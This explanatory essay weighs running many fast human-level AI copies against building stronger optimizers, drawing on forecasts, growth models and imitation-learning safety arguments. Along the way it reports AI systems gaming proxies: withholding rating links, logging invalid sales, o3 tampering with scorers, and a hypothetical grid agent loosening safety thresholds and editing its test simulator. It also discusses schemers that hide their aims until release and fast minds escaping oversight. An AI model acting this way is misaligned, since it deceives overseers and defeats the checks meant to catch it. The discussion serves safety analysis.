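# Fast Parallel Copies of Human-Level AI as an Alternative to Stronger Optimization

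## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Running many fast copies of a human-level AI is a proposed way to get transformative research from AI without building a mind much more capable than a person's. Each copy would be about as good at intellectual work as a competent professional. A developer would run thousands or millions of copies of one trained model, each thinking many times faster than a human researcher, and set them to work on hard scientific problems. The question is whether these copies can produce important research, so that nobody has to build or select for a much more capable mind.

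The forum essay *How large of an army could you make* describes the simplest version of the proposal, which is to build a human-level AI using imitation of people and feedback from them, copy it many times, and have the copies solve alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) or do other needed work. The essay's rough estimate for 2050 was a million copies, each running at 100 times human speed, on no more hardware than it took to train the model. Together they would do about 270,000 years of work per day, compared with about 550 for all the AI researchers at the time of the essay. The estimate's error bars span three to six orders of magnitude, so the figures give little more than a sense of scale.

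OpenAI once planned along these lines. Jan Leike, who co-led its team for aligning superintelligence, described the plan in a 2023 episode of the podcast AXRP, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. OpenAI would train a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then ask it to figure out how to align superintelligence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a more theoretical version that uses a language model trained to predict text. If a user shows the model evidence that a researcher has just started a project and asks what an observer would see a year later, a good enough model has to work out the year of thinking in between. The user gets the product of a long research process while the model is still predicting a human.

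Because of Goodhart's law, none of these plans takes the seemingly direct route of scoring a system's results and pushing the score as high as possible.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking the real goal when people or machines optimize hard for the measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that Goodhart noticed this in monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to collapse once authorities used them for control. Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

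A company that wants to serve its customers well can't measure good service directly, so it relies on customer ratings. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) turned this situation into a test in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. An AI model acts as a support agent and is instructed to share a rating link at the end of each conversation. Some of the simulated customers are satisfied and others are belligerent. The model can raise its average rating without improving its service by withholding the link from angry customers. In another of their eight settings, a model that is short of its sales quota can reach it by logging an invalid sale. Every frontier model they tested gamed the measure at least some of the time in most of the settings.

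The rating is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what people really want. Almost all ambitious uses of AI need a proxy because good research, like good service, is hard to measure directly.

The damage a proxy does depends on how wrong it can be at the extremes. Each score can be treated as true quality plus an error. Selecting the highest score favors both high quality and lucky error, and whichever can take more extreme values dominates. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that harder selection keeps helping if true quality has the longer tail. As the error's tail grows longer by comparison, harder selection first stops helping and then does harm. These results hold for particular families of probability distributions, but they explain why the same practice can be harmless with one proxy and ruinous with another.

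*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalizes the worry. It studies an AI that chooses whatever leads to the highest-scoring outcome, and gives conditions under which a safe score would require an impractical amount of information about what people want. Its example is a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software and is scored partly on reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator that tests its code. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe because causing a nationwide blackout takes skill. The main theorem makes the strong assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, and the paper relaxes this assumption only in part.

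They also prove a companion result called Goldilocks' law. If the AI stays close enough to a harmless baseline, even a proxy that carries very little information can improve on that baseline. The theorem shows that a right amount of restraint exists, but not how to find it. The many-copies proposal is in effect a guess that the right amount is what keeps the AI at roughly human ability and human manner.

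### Selection, and what it starts from

Selection means producing several candidates and keeping those that score best on a proxy. The simplest kind is best-of-n, which draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning also selects, by strengthening whatever behaviour earned a high score. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models before and after such training, the rate of gaming rose by 32% to 170%.

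The strength of selection can be measured in bits, with each bit halving the field of candidates. Keeping the better of two candidates is one bit, keeping the best of four is two, and keeping the best of 1,000 is about ten, since ten halvings reduce 1,000 to roughly one. *How to measure optimisation power* gives 19.9 bits for the best of a million random tries. The unit goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which measures the power of a process by how improbable it would be to do equally well by chance. Bits measure how rare a result is rather than how good it is, so a solution may be thousands of bits harder to find than the human one and only slightly better.

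The count also depends on the pool of outcomes it is measured against. Yudkowsky used all possible outcomes, and by that standard any competent page of prose is already highly optimized, because shuffling letters would almost never produce it. The proposal instead uses the human-like distribution, which is the range of outputs, with their frequencies, that human workers would produce on the same task. If ten thousand professionals were given the same research question, most would return sound, unremarkable work, some would make mistakes, a few would do something excellent, and a very few would cheat. An AI with a human-like distribution would produce the same mixture. Strong optimization here means selecting so hard that the result would almost never appear in that mixture.

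Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that keeping an AI within the human-like distribution limits what it can do. An AI trained to imitate human actions is scored on the actions themselves, so it has no incentive to seek a good score through harmful means. But the main appeal of superintelligence is that it could do things nobody knows how to do, and for that a designer has to reward outcomes, such as curing a disease, however the AI achieves them. The proposal is a bet that running many fast copies of a human-level AI can recover much of the capability lost by relying on imitation.

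### What a lab can do with 1,000 runs

Suppose a lab can afford 1,000 runs of a human-level reasoner, each equivalent to one day of professional work. It can use them in three ways.

The lab can hand out 1,000 different tasks and use each of the 1,000 ordinary pieces of work that come back.

It can give one copy a single task and 1,000 times as long to work on it. That is nearly three years of unbroken work, which takes ten days at 100 times human speed. The copy can follow a line of thought to its end, discover that it was wrong and start again.

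It can also run one task 1,000 times and keep the highest-scoring answer. This is the only use that selects on a score, and it applies about ten bits of selection.

The difference between running copies on separate tasks and running them all on the same task matters when some runs go wrong. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, for instance by tampering with the scoring. At that rate, if the lab ran 1,000 separate tasks, about seven results would be cheats, and each would spoil one task. If the lab instead made 1,000 attempts at one task and kept the one with the top score, about seven attempts would still be cheats. If cheating earns the top score, the lab would almost certainly keep a cheat, since the chance that 1,000 runs contain none is below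 one in a thousand.

In practice, many of the attempts at cheating that METR examined failed, and on tasks with a capped score, a successful cheat can only match an honest success. The rate of cheating also varies widely, and on one task in a different set, o3 eventually cheated in every run. Still, METR found many of its examples by looking for suspiciously high scores, and best-of-n selects the highest-scoring attempt. In one case, the model's program fetched an answer that the scoring system had already computed, and so appeared to run almost infinitely fast. No honest program could have beaten it, so the scoring error in this case had a very long tail.

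Ten bits of optimization are not necessarily ruinous. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) treats best-of-n as a way to optimize only a little. In the company's work on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could optimize the proxy a good deal before true quality began to fall, and best-of-n would have needed around 60,000 samples to optimize it as much. A lab with a sound proxy might therefore pick the best of 1,000 and get good results. The proposal's advantage is that the lab doesn't have to find out whether its proxy is sound, because the proposal relies on the first two uses, which are doing more tasks and spending more time on each.

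### Speed and numbers without quality

Those two uses correspond to two of the three forms of superintelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in the book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, sets them out:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves when somebody adds more of them or organises them better.
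- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, as humans can do work that is closed to other animals.

The proposal relies on speed and numbers rather than quality. Speed and numbers aren't interchangeable, because numbers help only where a task splits into parts, and the parts then have to communicate. *How large of an army could you make* illustrates this with a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad: a billion people with one second to solve it would fail, while one person with a billion seconds, about 31 years, should succeed. Research builds on earlier research, so much of it also has to be done in sequence.

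Bostrom also held that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so doing without quality superintelligence may only be temporary. In Leike's version it was explicitly temporary, because the human-level AI researchers were meant to prepare for superintelligence.

A human scientist cannot be sped up a hundredfold or duplicated, but with software both are engineering problems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists the advantages that grow with computing power. More hardware speeds up a program's internal processing, and current models already take in several books in seconds. Working memory can be far larger than a person's. A program can move from one computer to another, and an operator can halt and resume it. Copying is lossless and includes what the system has learned as well as its code, so one well-trained specialist can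 become ten thousand within hours. The copies can then share their experience directly, without speech or writing. Cost also favours the idea. If the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year, which Genewein and colleagues consider conservative, a job that costs a billion dollars today will cost about a quarter of a million in six years.

They write that running more instances of the same system does not make the individual model more intelligent, but could be enough to staff large organisations that are collectively much more capable. They define superintelligence as outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and they allow that a collective of millions of instances might do this. By that definition, the proposal could produce a superintelligent organisation even though it aims to avoid building a superintelligent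 mind.

### What has to be true

The proposal depends on two claims. The first is that many fast copies of an ordinary researcher can produce the research that people would otherwise want a much stronger system for. The second is that if one human-like copy is safe, many copies working together are safe too.

The second claim has some formal support for a single copy. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the person it copies. It takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it, and otherwise asks the person to act. They prove that if an event would be unlikely with the person in charge, its probability with the imitator in charge is bounded, and that the requests for help become rare. In a toy simulation of a travel agent with fussy clients, the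 imitator asked for help about 490 times in some 33,000 steps, and no client quit in 20 trials. The proof assumes that the person's behavior belongs to a class of possibilities known in advance.

Many runs can be dangerous even when a single run is very safe. If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous act, a million independent runs will include at least one such act about 63% of the time. Even a single copy may not be human-like. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that developers train an AI to imitate almost everything people have written, not any one person, so that it can draw on a breadth of knowledge no individual has. Tools and speed then widen the gap. METR also found evidence of a difference: its human testers had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did. Hubinger and colleagues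 disagree about the effect of running many copies, arguing that simulating many slightly superhuman minds over long periods does not raise the system above that level.

People who accept most of these facts still hold three different views. The first is that fast copies are enough, because human-level work at sufficient scale would compress decades of research into a few years and leave no need for anything stronger. The second is that more workers cannot replace a better mind, because some discoveries depend on ideas that ordinary researchers would not reach however many of them there were or however long they worked. The third is that enough scale is itself strong optimization, because a workforce that large tries, compares and discards so much that its results leave the human-like distribution, which brings back the danger the proposal was meant to avoid.

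## The view that fast copies are enough

People who think fast copies are enough start from how much work the copies could do. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known such forecast in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei pointed out that a developer could reuse the hardware that trained a powerful model to run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. His main prediction, which the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) reproduces, was that biology and medicine would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

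That is a speed-up of about ten, which is far smaller than the number of copies multiplied by their speed. Amodei explained the difference by applying an idea from economics, marginal returns, to intelligence. The marginal return to an input is how much more a business would produce with one more unit of it while the other inputs stayed fixed. Greater intelligence doesn't make cells grow faster, data may be scarce, and the law requires drug trials on people. Extra thinking helps until it reaches one of these limits. Amodei expected clever researchers to find ways round many of them eventually, for instance by designing better experiments.

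Amodei returned to this picture in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he imagined a country of 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in about 2027. Fortune (2026) reports that he thought such AI might be one to two years away and suggested it could be the most serious national security threat in a century.

The copies in both essays reason at far above human level, so only a weaker version of Amodei's argument supports the proposal. Some of his evidence even counts against it. He observed that a tiny number of biologists, often the same people repeatedly, made most of the field's great discoveries, and he took this as a sign of skill. If he is right, a million competent professionals might achieve much less than a million laureates. His CRISPR example supports the proposal better. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial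 defence against viruses, since the 1980s, but took about 25 more years to see that they could use it to edit genes. A much larger workforce of ordinary ability might have realised this sooner because more people would have been looking.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further in a podcast interview on December 6, 2026, saying that one year of AI-assisted research could rival 100 to 1,000 years of progress, with some teams reaching 10,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), according to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress* (2026). He said computing power was the bottleneck, and that institutions were a separate limit because they may not absorb discoveries as fast as machines make them. A drug candidate found within weeks would still have to go through trials, manufacturing and approval.

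A Chinese translation of the interview, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), lists the teams of agents among its main points, as another way to scale AI besides making each model stronger. Ten thousand agents can work on one problem without a leader and without disputes over credit. They also drop an idea as soon as a better one turns up, which human teams find hard.

In the same interview, Altman proposed a cap on how intelligent models may be relative to people, which could rise as people became better able to understand the machines. OpenAI suggests measuring models against the cap using perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, together with safety evaluations. Capping each model while using ever larger teams of them would come close to the many-copies proposal, though Altman warned that even human-level AI could cause serious accidents. OpenAI isn't currently taking this approach.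 Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that Altman expects the company's next models to be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe.

### A model of research progress

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse rely much less on genius. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use a formula from the economics of growth to estimate how much faster technology would advance if AI added to the supply of researchers:

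g = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here g is the percentage by which technology improves each year. S is total research effort, which can be thought of as the number of human and AI researchers. A is the level technology has reached. The constant α only scales the formula to match today's pace of progress.

The result depends mainly on the two exponents. The first, λ (lambda), is the duplication parameter. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse set it at 3/4 because researchers working in parallel partly repeat one another's work, so doubling their number makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast. The second, β (beta), measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. They set it at 2.4, which means that each time technology doubles, the same researchers improve it at about a fifth of the previous rate, and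 restoring the old rate takes roughly nine times as many of them.

This explains why progress has not already exploded. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, which multiplies it by about 50 over a century. With these exponents, a fiftyfold increase in effort makes technology only about 3.4 times as advanced.

The case for an explosion rests on how much faster AI effort grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold a year. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) at its release in late 2022. Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04 per million. The hardware available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives an AI population that grows 25-fold a year.

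Their cautious forecast assumes much less. In it, power limits have stopped training runs from growing, and AI is not speeding up its own improvement in a feedback loop. Efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year and hardware twofold, so AI effort grows fivefold a year. The forecast starts when AI does about as much research as the world's roughly ten million human researchers. Ten years later, AI effort is about ten million times larger, and they calculate that technology has advanced as far as it would in more than 300 years at today's rate.

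A rough calculation shows where the figure comes from. A ten-million-fold increase in effort can support technology about 150 times as advanced, which ordinary growth would take a little over four centuries to reach. Technology needs a few years to catch up with such a sudden increase, so some of that progress would come after the decade ends.

The exact value of λ matters less than the growth in research effort. A lower λ makes the extra AI researchers less useful, but it also means a "normal" century contains less progress, because growth in the number of human researchers contributes less to it. With λ at 0.4 and everything else the same, the formula still gives well over a century of progress in the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress into ten years would require research effort to grow about 600-fold, or roughly double every year.

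This model is useful to the many-copies proposal mainly because none of the growth has to come from smarter AI. The fivefold yearly increase can come entirely from lower running costs and more hardware, with each copy no more capable at the end of the decade than at the start. MacAskill and Moorhouse think developers would use some of the gains to build smarter models, and that this would speed up progress further. A lab that kept its models at human level would give up that extra speed but could still get the 300 years.

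The argument starts from AI that is more capable than "human-level" suggests. MacAskill and Moorhouse define artificial general intelligence as performance above at least 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and at the start of the decade they consider, AI can do almost all the thinking work that research needs. They also note that in some fields exceptional researchers are hundreds of times as productive as their peers. The formula counts such a person as several hundred ordinary researchers, which is fair if several hundred ordinary researchers could together do the same work. Critics of the proposal deny that they could.

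The formula also gives a way to check Altman's range. If 4% growth in research effort supports today's pace of progress, a century of progress in a single year would take several thousand times today's effort, which is within the range that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. A thousand years of progress in one year would take more than a billion billion times today's effort, because β makes each further century of progress take much more effort than the last. On this model, the lower end of Altman's range is ambitious, and no number of human-level copies could reach the upper end.

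### More copies or faster copies

If λ is 3/4, ten times as many copies raise the pace of progress by a factor of 10^(3/4), or about 5.6, and a thousand times as many raise it by a factor of about 178. The rest of the work is duplicated, because copies that start from the same knowledge at the same moment often try the same things.

Speed avoids this loss because each step can build on the one before. If copies think ten times as fast and thinking is the only bottleneck, the whole project moves ten times as fast.

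The figures in *How large of an army could you make* show how much this matters. The essay's million fast copies would do about 500 times as much work as the roughly 200,000 human AI researchers it counts. If all of that work came from extra workers, the formula would give a pace about 105 times as fast. But there are only five times as many copies as humans, and each copy works 100 times as fast. Having five times as many workers makes the pace 3.3 times as fast, and the hundredfold speed raises that to about 330 times. The same amount of computing therefore produces about three times as much progress if it is used for speed where possible, rather than for more copies.

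The advantage of fast copies shrinks when a project has to wait for something. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 80 are thinking and 20 are waiting for a laboratory culture to grow. Copies that think ten times as fast finish it in 28 days, a speedup of 3.6 times. Copies that think 100 times as fast still need almost 21 days, and no increase in thinking speed will bring the total below 20.

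MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments, equipment and physical labour would hold research back, but they give several answers. Overall progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and the parts of biology that rely on simulation could raise it even if particle physics barely moved. In the slower fields, researchers could reanalyse existing data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of thought on choosing and designing the rest. People, and later robots, could also run many more experiments at once.

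To allow for the delays, they raise their estimate of the increase in effort needed to make a century of progress in a decade from about a thousandfold to ten thousandfold. The higher figure is a guess, but their cautious forecast is a thousand times higher still, so the conclusion would hold even if the guess were badly wrong.

Under the averaging argument, though, a century of progress that came mostly from mathematics and software would satisfy the forecast, even if it brought few medical cures. Amodei's forecast is bolder in this respect because it concerns biology, where thinking is least likely to be the only bottleneck. In the 凤凰网 translation, Altman expects clear breakthroughs in biology and medicine but says it is hard to tell how much research will slow down once it depends on physical experiments, and that experts in different fields disagree widely.

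Many supporters of the proposal most want the copies to do alignment research, which needs few slow physical experiments. It does need experiments on AI models, which use computing power that could otherwise run more copies.

### How many copies there could be

All of this depends on a developer being able to run many copies. Developers will probably be able to, because training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, and the training hardware is still available when training ends.

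A 2023 calculation estimates how fast the hardware used to train a language model could run it afterwards. Training takes roughly three times as much computing per token as running the finished model, because the computer has to work out how to adjust the model as well as compute its output. The hardware that trained a model can therefore produce about three times as many tokens per second as it processed during training. At the time, the world's AI chips could perform about 4 × 10^21 operations per second. If a quarter of that capacity spent a year training one model, the same chips could then run the model at about 23 million tokens per second.

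People often convert that figure into a number of workers, but the number depends on how fast each one thinks. If one token equals about one second of a researcher's thought, the chips would do the work of 23 million researchers thinking day and night. Each copy of a model produces one stream of tokens. At 50 tokens per second, a plausible speed for a well-tuned future system, the chips would run about 500,000 copies, each working at about 50 times human speed. Because of λ, that is better than 23 million copies at human speed.

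The training methods of the time meant that developers of larger models could run more copies, even though each copy took more computing to run. Developers trained a model with ten times as many adjustable values on about ten times as much text, so training took 100 times as much computing while running the model took only ten times as much. A developer with enough chips for the larger training run could therefore run ten times as many copies.

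*How large of an army could you make* uses a different method to reach its estimate of a million copies in 2050. The essay divides the computing used in training by the computing a copy would need for a year of work, and spreads the result over a training run of about 60 days. Its least certain input is the computing needed for one second of human-level thought, which it puts at 10^17 operations. Using the 10^14 figure from Holden Karnofsky, another forecaster, would raise the amount of work a thousandfold.

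Estimates of speed vary almost as widely. The essay cites a calculation that Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind, could in principle produce a token every 0.7 milliseconds, around 1,000 times as fast as a person types. In 2023 the paid version of OpenAI's GPT-4 usually delivered 20 tokens per second or fewer, because a company that serves many customers at once gives up speed to keep costs down.

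Both estimates depend on the first human-level AI needing a large training run. If someone found a way for models to learn from far less text, as people do, a small training run might be enough, and the developer would own fewer chips to run copies on. But the owners of the world's other chips would have good reason to use them for such a model.

These numbers favour the proposal. If hardware can produce many millions of tokens per second, AI will do more research than people well before each token is worth as much as a second of a researcher's thought. The first AI workforce to outdo human researchers would then consist of rather ordinary thinkers that spend a long time on each problem and divide it into many small tasks. Developers would have this workforce before they had a much stronger mind. That conclusion assumes numbers and speed can make up for a lack of ability. If they can't, people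 will do most of the important research until AI becomes good enough, and will then fall behind very quickly.

### Why imitating people might be safe

For the proposal to work, the copies must be safe as well as productive. Michael Cohen, one of the designers of the imitator that asks for help when unsure, has argued most directly that they would be safe. In the forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* he suggested putting a group of happy, cooperative people in a house with a computer, showing them text, pictures and video, and recording everything they type in reply. A program would learn to predict what the group would type next. After enough practice, the developers would stop training it and run very many copies at high speed.

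Cohen hoped that such a workforce could help the world coordinate to stop anyone from building a dangerous superhuman AI. He admitted that someone would still have to persuade every serious lab to stick to imitation, a task he called neither trivial nor hopeless.

The main argument comes from Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they had, so an AI that seized control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a person. An imitator is trained to be hard to tell apart from people, so the better the training works, the less likely this outcome becomes. Reinforcement learning instead trains an AI to be as competent as possible, and Cohen and Hutter think a sufficiently capable long-term planner trained this way probably would threaten human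 survival.

Most objections suppose that something dangerous could develop inside the imitator. Predicting a person well may require choosing what to think about, and the part of the program that makes these choices might develop the goal of gaining more computing power and seize it. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part's choices would only ever have affected the surrounding calculation. The simplest explanation of its experience would then be that its choices affect nothing else, so it would have no reason to plan for the outside world.

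David Krueger raised a different worry, that perfect planning may be simpler to describe than human planning. A program that sees people pursue a goal might conclude that they are doing whatever best achieves it, and then pursue the goal without human limits. Cohen answered that the data rule this out, because people in the recordings never take over the world to make sure they finish a task. A program that expected perfect planning from them would keep making wrong predictions.

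The answer works well for an ideal learner that weighs every hypothesis against all the evidence. In the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*, Krueger replied that neural networks may learn more unevenly. A network might learn to plan all at once and only later learn how lazy and cautious human planning is, and it could be dangerous in the meantime. Developers could reduce this risk by not letting a network act until it is fully trained, but they would have to know when training was complete.

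The most worrying possibility is an AI with its own aims that imitates people during training only so that its developers will release it. Cohen and Hutter argue that training would tend to remove these aims. Some part of such a network must work out what a person would do, while the scheming part does nothing useful except approve the result. They write that a rock could do that job, so training should gradually replace the scheming part with something equally simple, or put its capacity to better use. They acknowledge that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

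Another objection, from a commenter on Cohen's post, is that somebody would build a dangerous AI before a safe imitator. The commenter argued that an imitator accurate enough to be safe is much harder to build than an AI that just pursues goals, because the imitator has to reproduce even the human quirks that have nothing to do with the task. Cohen answered that an AI able to outwit humanity would also need a detailed understanding of how people think, so the two should be about equally difficult. The commenter granted this for the sake of argument, but added that a safe imitator must also get human values right, while a dangerous AI needs only a rough idea of them.

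Events have supported Cohen on this point more than the commenter expected. The first AI systems with broad abilities began as programs trained to predict human writing. But developers then trained those programs further to get results, the step Cohen wanted them to avoid.

Cohen's argument is weakest where it goes from one person to a million fast copies. No human has ever taken control of humanity, but that record doesn't include anyone with a million copies of themselves that think 100 times as fast as everyone else. Recordings of people at a keyboard show what people do in ordinary circumstances. Some readers of the post worried that people, and so their imitations, are not safe in extreme circumstances.

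Cohen's partial reply was that the operators would still hand out the tasks and rewards, and that reasonably content copies doing tasks within human ability would have to be very unlike people to organise a rebellion against their own interests. Copies with small errors in their human values would also still be far from indifferent to human life. This makes a rebellion less likely, but only if the operators can follow what a workforce of that size is doing.

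### More thinking or a stronger model

Supporters of the proposal need the copies to be safer than the alternative that does the same amount of useful work, but not perfectly safe.

A lab with ten times as much computing power as last year can train a stronger model, or it can let its current model think for longer and run in more copies. Either would make the lab more productive. On this view, the second option adds more usefulness for each unit of added danger, because the danger depends mostly on how much a model can do between points where people can check its work. A longer chain of ordinary thoughts contains more work but also more of these points, while a stronger model may, in a single step, make a leap that nobody can follow.

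A large workforce of human-level copies might stay checkable for three reasons. People can read what the copies write to one another and would rarely find a thought they couldn't have had themselves. Running the whole workforce is so expensive that a lab could rarely afford to train it as a unit on final results, so the copies would have little chance to develop a code that people can't read. And because each copy does a small piece of the work, people could reward it for steps that look sensible on careful reading instead of for whatever happened to succeed.

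The last of these, taken seriously, means judging a copy's program by reading it, without running it to see whether it works. A competitor that tests its programs and rewards the ones that pass will probably move faster.

Developments since 2023 have also weakened the first two. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 became much better at hard problems by thinking for longer, as supporters expected. But o3's results may have depended on training that rewarded whole chains of thought for reaching the right final answer, and such training favors whatever writing helps the model succeed, whether or not people can read it. Long chains are in any case harder to supervise than many short tasks, because a reader who starts in the middle first has to catch up on everything before it.

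The comparison is also less favourable when a model's abilities are uneven. A model might match a typical professional at most tasks and be far better than any human at a few, as today's models often are. On those tasks, people could not follow its reasoning even one step at a time and might have to judge it by its results.

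## The view that numbers cannot replace a better mind

The forecasts in favour of fast copies treat research effort as a quantity, so enough ordinary researchers always equal an exceptional one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) notes that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and he finds that implausible.

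Critics of the proposal have three reasons to think that more copies cannot replace a better mind. The copies may lack an ability that extra time cannot supply, the work may not divide among so many of them, or they may spend most of their time waiting for events outside the computer.

### A dog's mind at high speed

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. He used the question to distinguish a "weakly superhuman" mind, much like Bostrom's speed superintelligence, from a "strongly superhuman" one, which would differ from a person's in some deeper way that he found hard to describe. He added that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

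The many-copies proposal aims for the weak kind, which Vinge did not consider harmless. He argued that a prisoner whose keepers thought a million times more slowly could, over years of the prisoner's time, come up with helpful-sounding advice that led to an escape. If Vinge is right on both points, fast copies would be hard to contain and would still miss the insights that people most want from AI.

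The main reply is that people, unlike dogs, can write down what they learn and study what others have found out. Without these abilities, a dog would learn little more in a thousand years than in one. People can also teach in a few years what took centuries to discover. This is how science got from Newton to quantum mechanics without any improvement in the human brain. Fast copies of a human-level mind would continue a process that has already worked, so a critic has to explain why it would stop.

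This may be because the process depended on rare people, as Amodei's observation about biology suggests. A million copies of one competent professional would not include such a person, and copies tend to think alike. The developer could copy an exceptional researcher instead, but would then be conceding that the quality of the mind matters.

Another explanation is the "abstraction barrier" discussed by Genewein and colleagues, the hypothesis that AI trained mainly on human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot form basic new ones from raw observation. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but limited to what people knew before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model would reason its way to general relativity. Human scientists did get from that starting point to relativity, so a system that couldn't would be human-level only at using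 concepts people had already worked out.

Recent mathematics is some evidence against the barrier. The economist Noah Smith notes on the blog Noahpinion that an AI model disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. However, mathematicians had already stated that problem precisely, while the barrier concerns concepts that scientists must draw from the physical world and test against it. Genewein and colleagues also allow that a large collective might go far beyond human level even if the barrier kept each copy there.

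Smith's essay raises a different doubt about the dog comparison, which is that intelligence may not go much higher than the human level. It quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who thinks of intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper limit. On this view, making a mind more intelligent is like making a ball rounder, and eventually the ball is so round that further work hardly matters. No machine would then be as far above people as people are above dogs, and most of the remaining gains would come from greater numbers, speed and memory.

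Smith gives examples of gains that don't require great intelligence. A country can build more data centres far more easily than it can raise its birth rate. An AI that watched every sensor in a rare-earth refinery could suggest small improvements and learn quickly from the ones that failed. Chinese refiners took four decades to accumulate such improvements.

Another of Smith's examples is less helpful to the proposal. Nature may contain regularities that are too diffuse for any person to grasp or explain, but that a computer could exploit by holding huge amounts of data in memory at once. If so, some kinds of science have always been beyond even large groups of people, and would also be beyond copies that kept to human ways of thinking. Chollet's limit is only a conjecture, and Smith treats it as one. The dog comparison also assumes that a large gap above human ability exists and that important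 discoveries lie on the other side of it, neither of which anybody has established.

### How many researchers can work at once

Even if every copy is as able as a good human scientist, a million of them may not be able to work usefully at the same time.

The growth formula in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes its λ of 3/4 from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who assumed the value rather than measured it. It may be reasonable for human research, where the workforce grows by a few percent a year, but the formula applies the same exponent to an increase of any size. With a million times as many researchers, progress would immediately become 1,000,000^(3/4), or about 31,600, times as fast, so a year of ordinary progress would take about 17 minutes, at least until new ideas became harder to find.

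In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Phil Trammell (2026) argues that extra researchers speed up progress only if somebody can divide the research into different useful tasks, have people or machines do them at the same time, and combine the results. A company that doubles everything it uses to make chairs can make at least twice as many by doing the same things twice, but doing the same research twice is mostly worthless because a second copy of a blueprint adds nothing.

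Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. However many of today's engineers join the team, they will not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably in several rounds. They could run many of the tests at once if they had an accurate simulator of the production line, but otherwise adding engineers cannot eliminate the time that the successive steps take.

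The simulator is an example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology, which is whatever lets people divide, coordinate and recombine research. Another is the software that Anthropic developed for running teams of AI agents. Trammell's proposal is that the scarcer of two inputs limits effective research:

effective research = the smaller of (raw research effort, the effort that current parallelization technology can use)

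Suppose a lab runs 100,000 copies but can divide its project among only 5,000. The other 95,000 contribute nothing until the lab finds a better way to split the work. Under the standard formula, going from 5,000 copies to 100,000 would make the project more than nine times as fast.

Trammell thinks a simple shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit in the past, which would explain why economists could leave the other one out. Automation could reverse this by making researchers abundant. The effect on an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves:

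- If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the limit makes no difference and the standard forecast stands.
- If it improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than research effort, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

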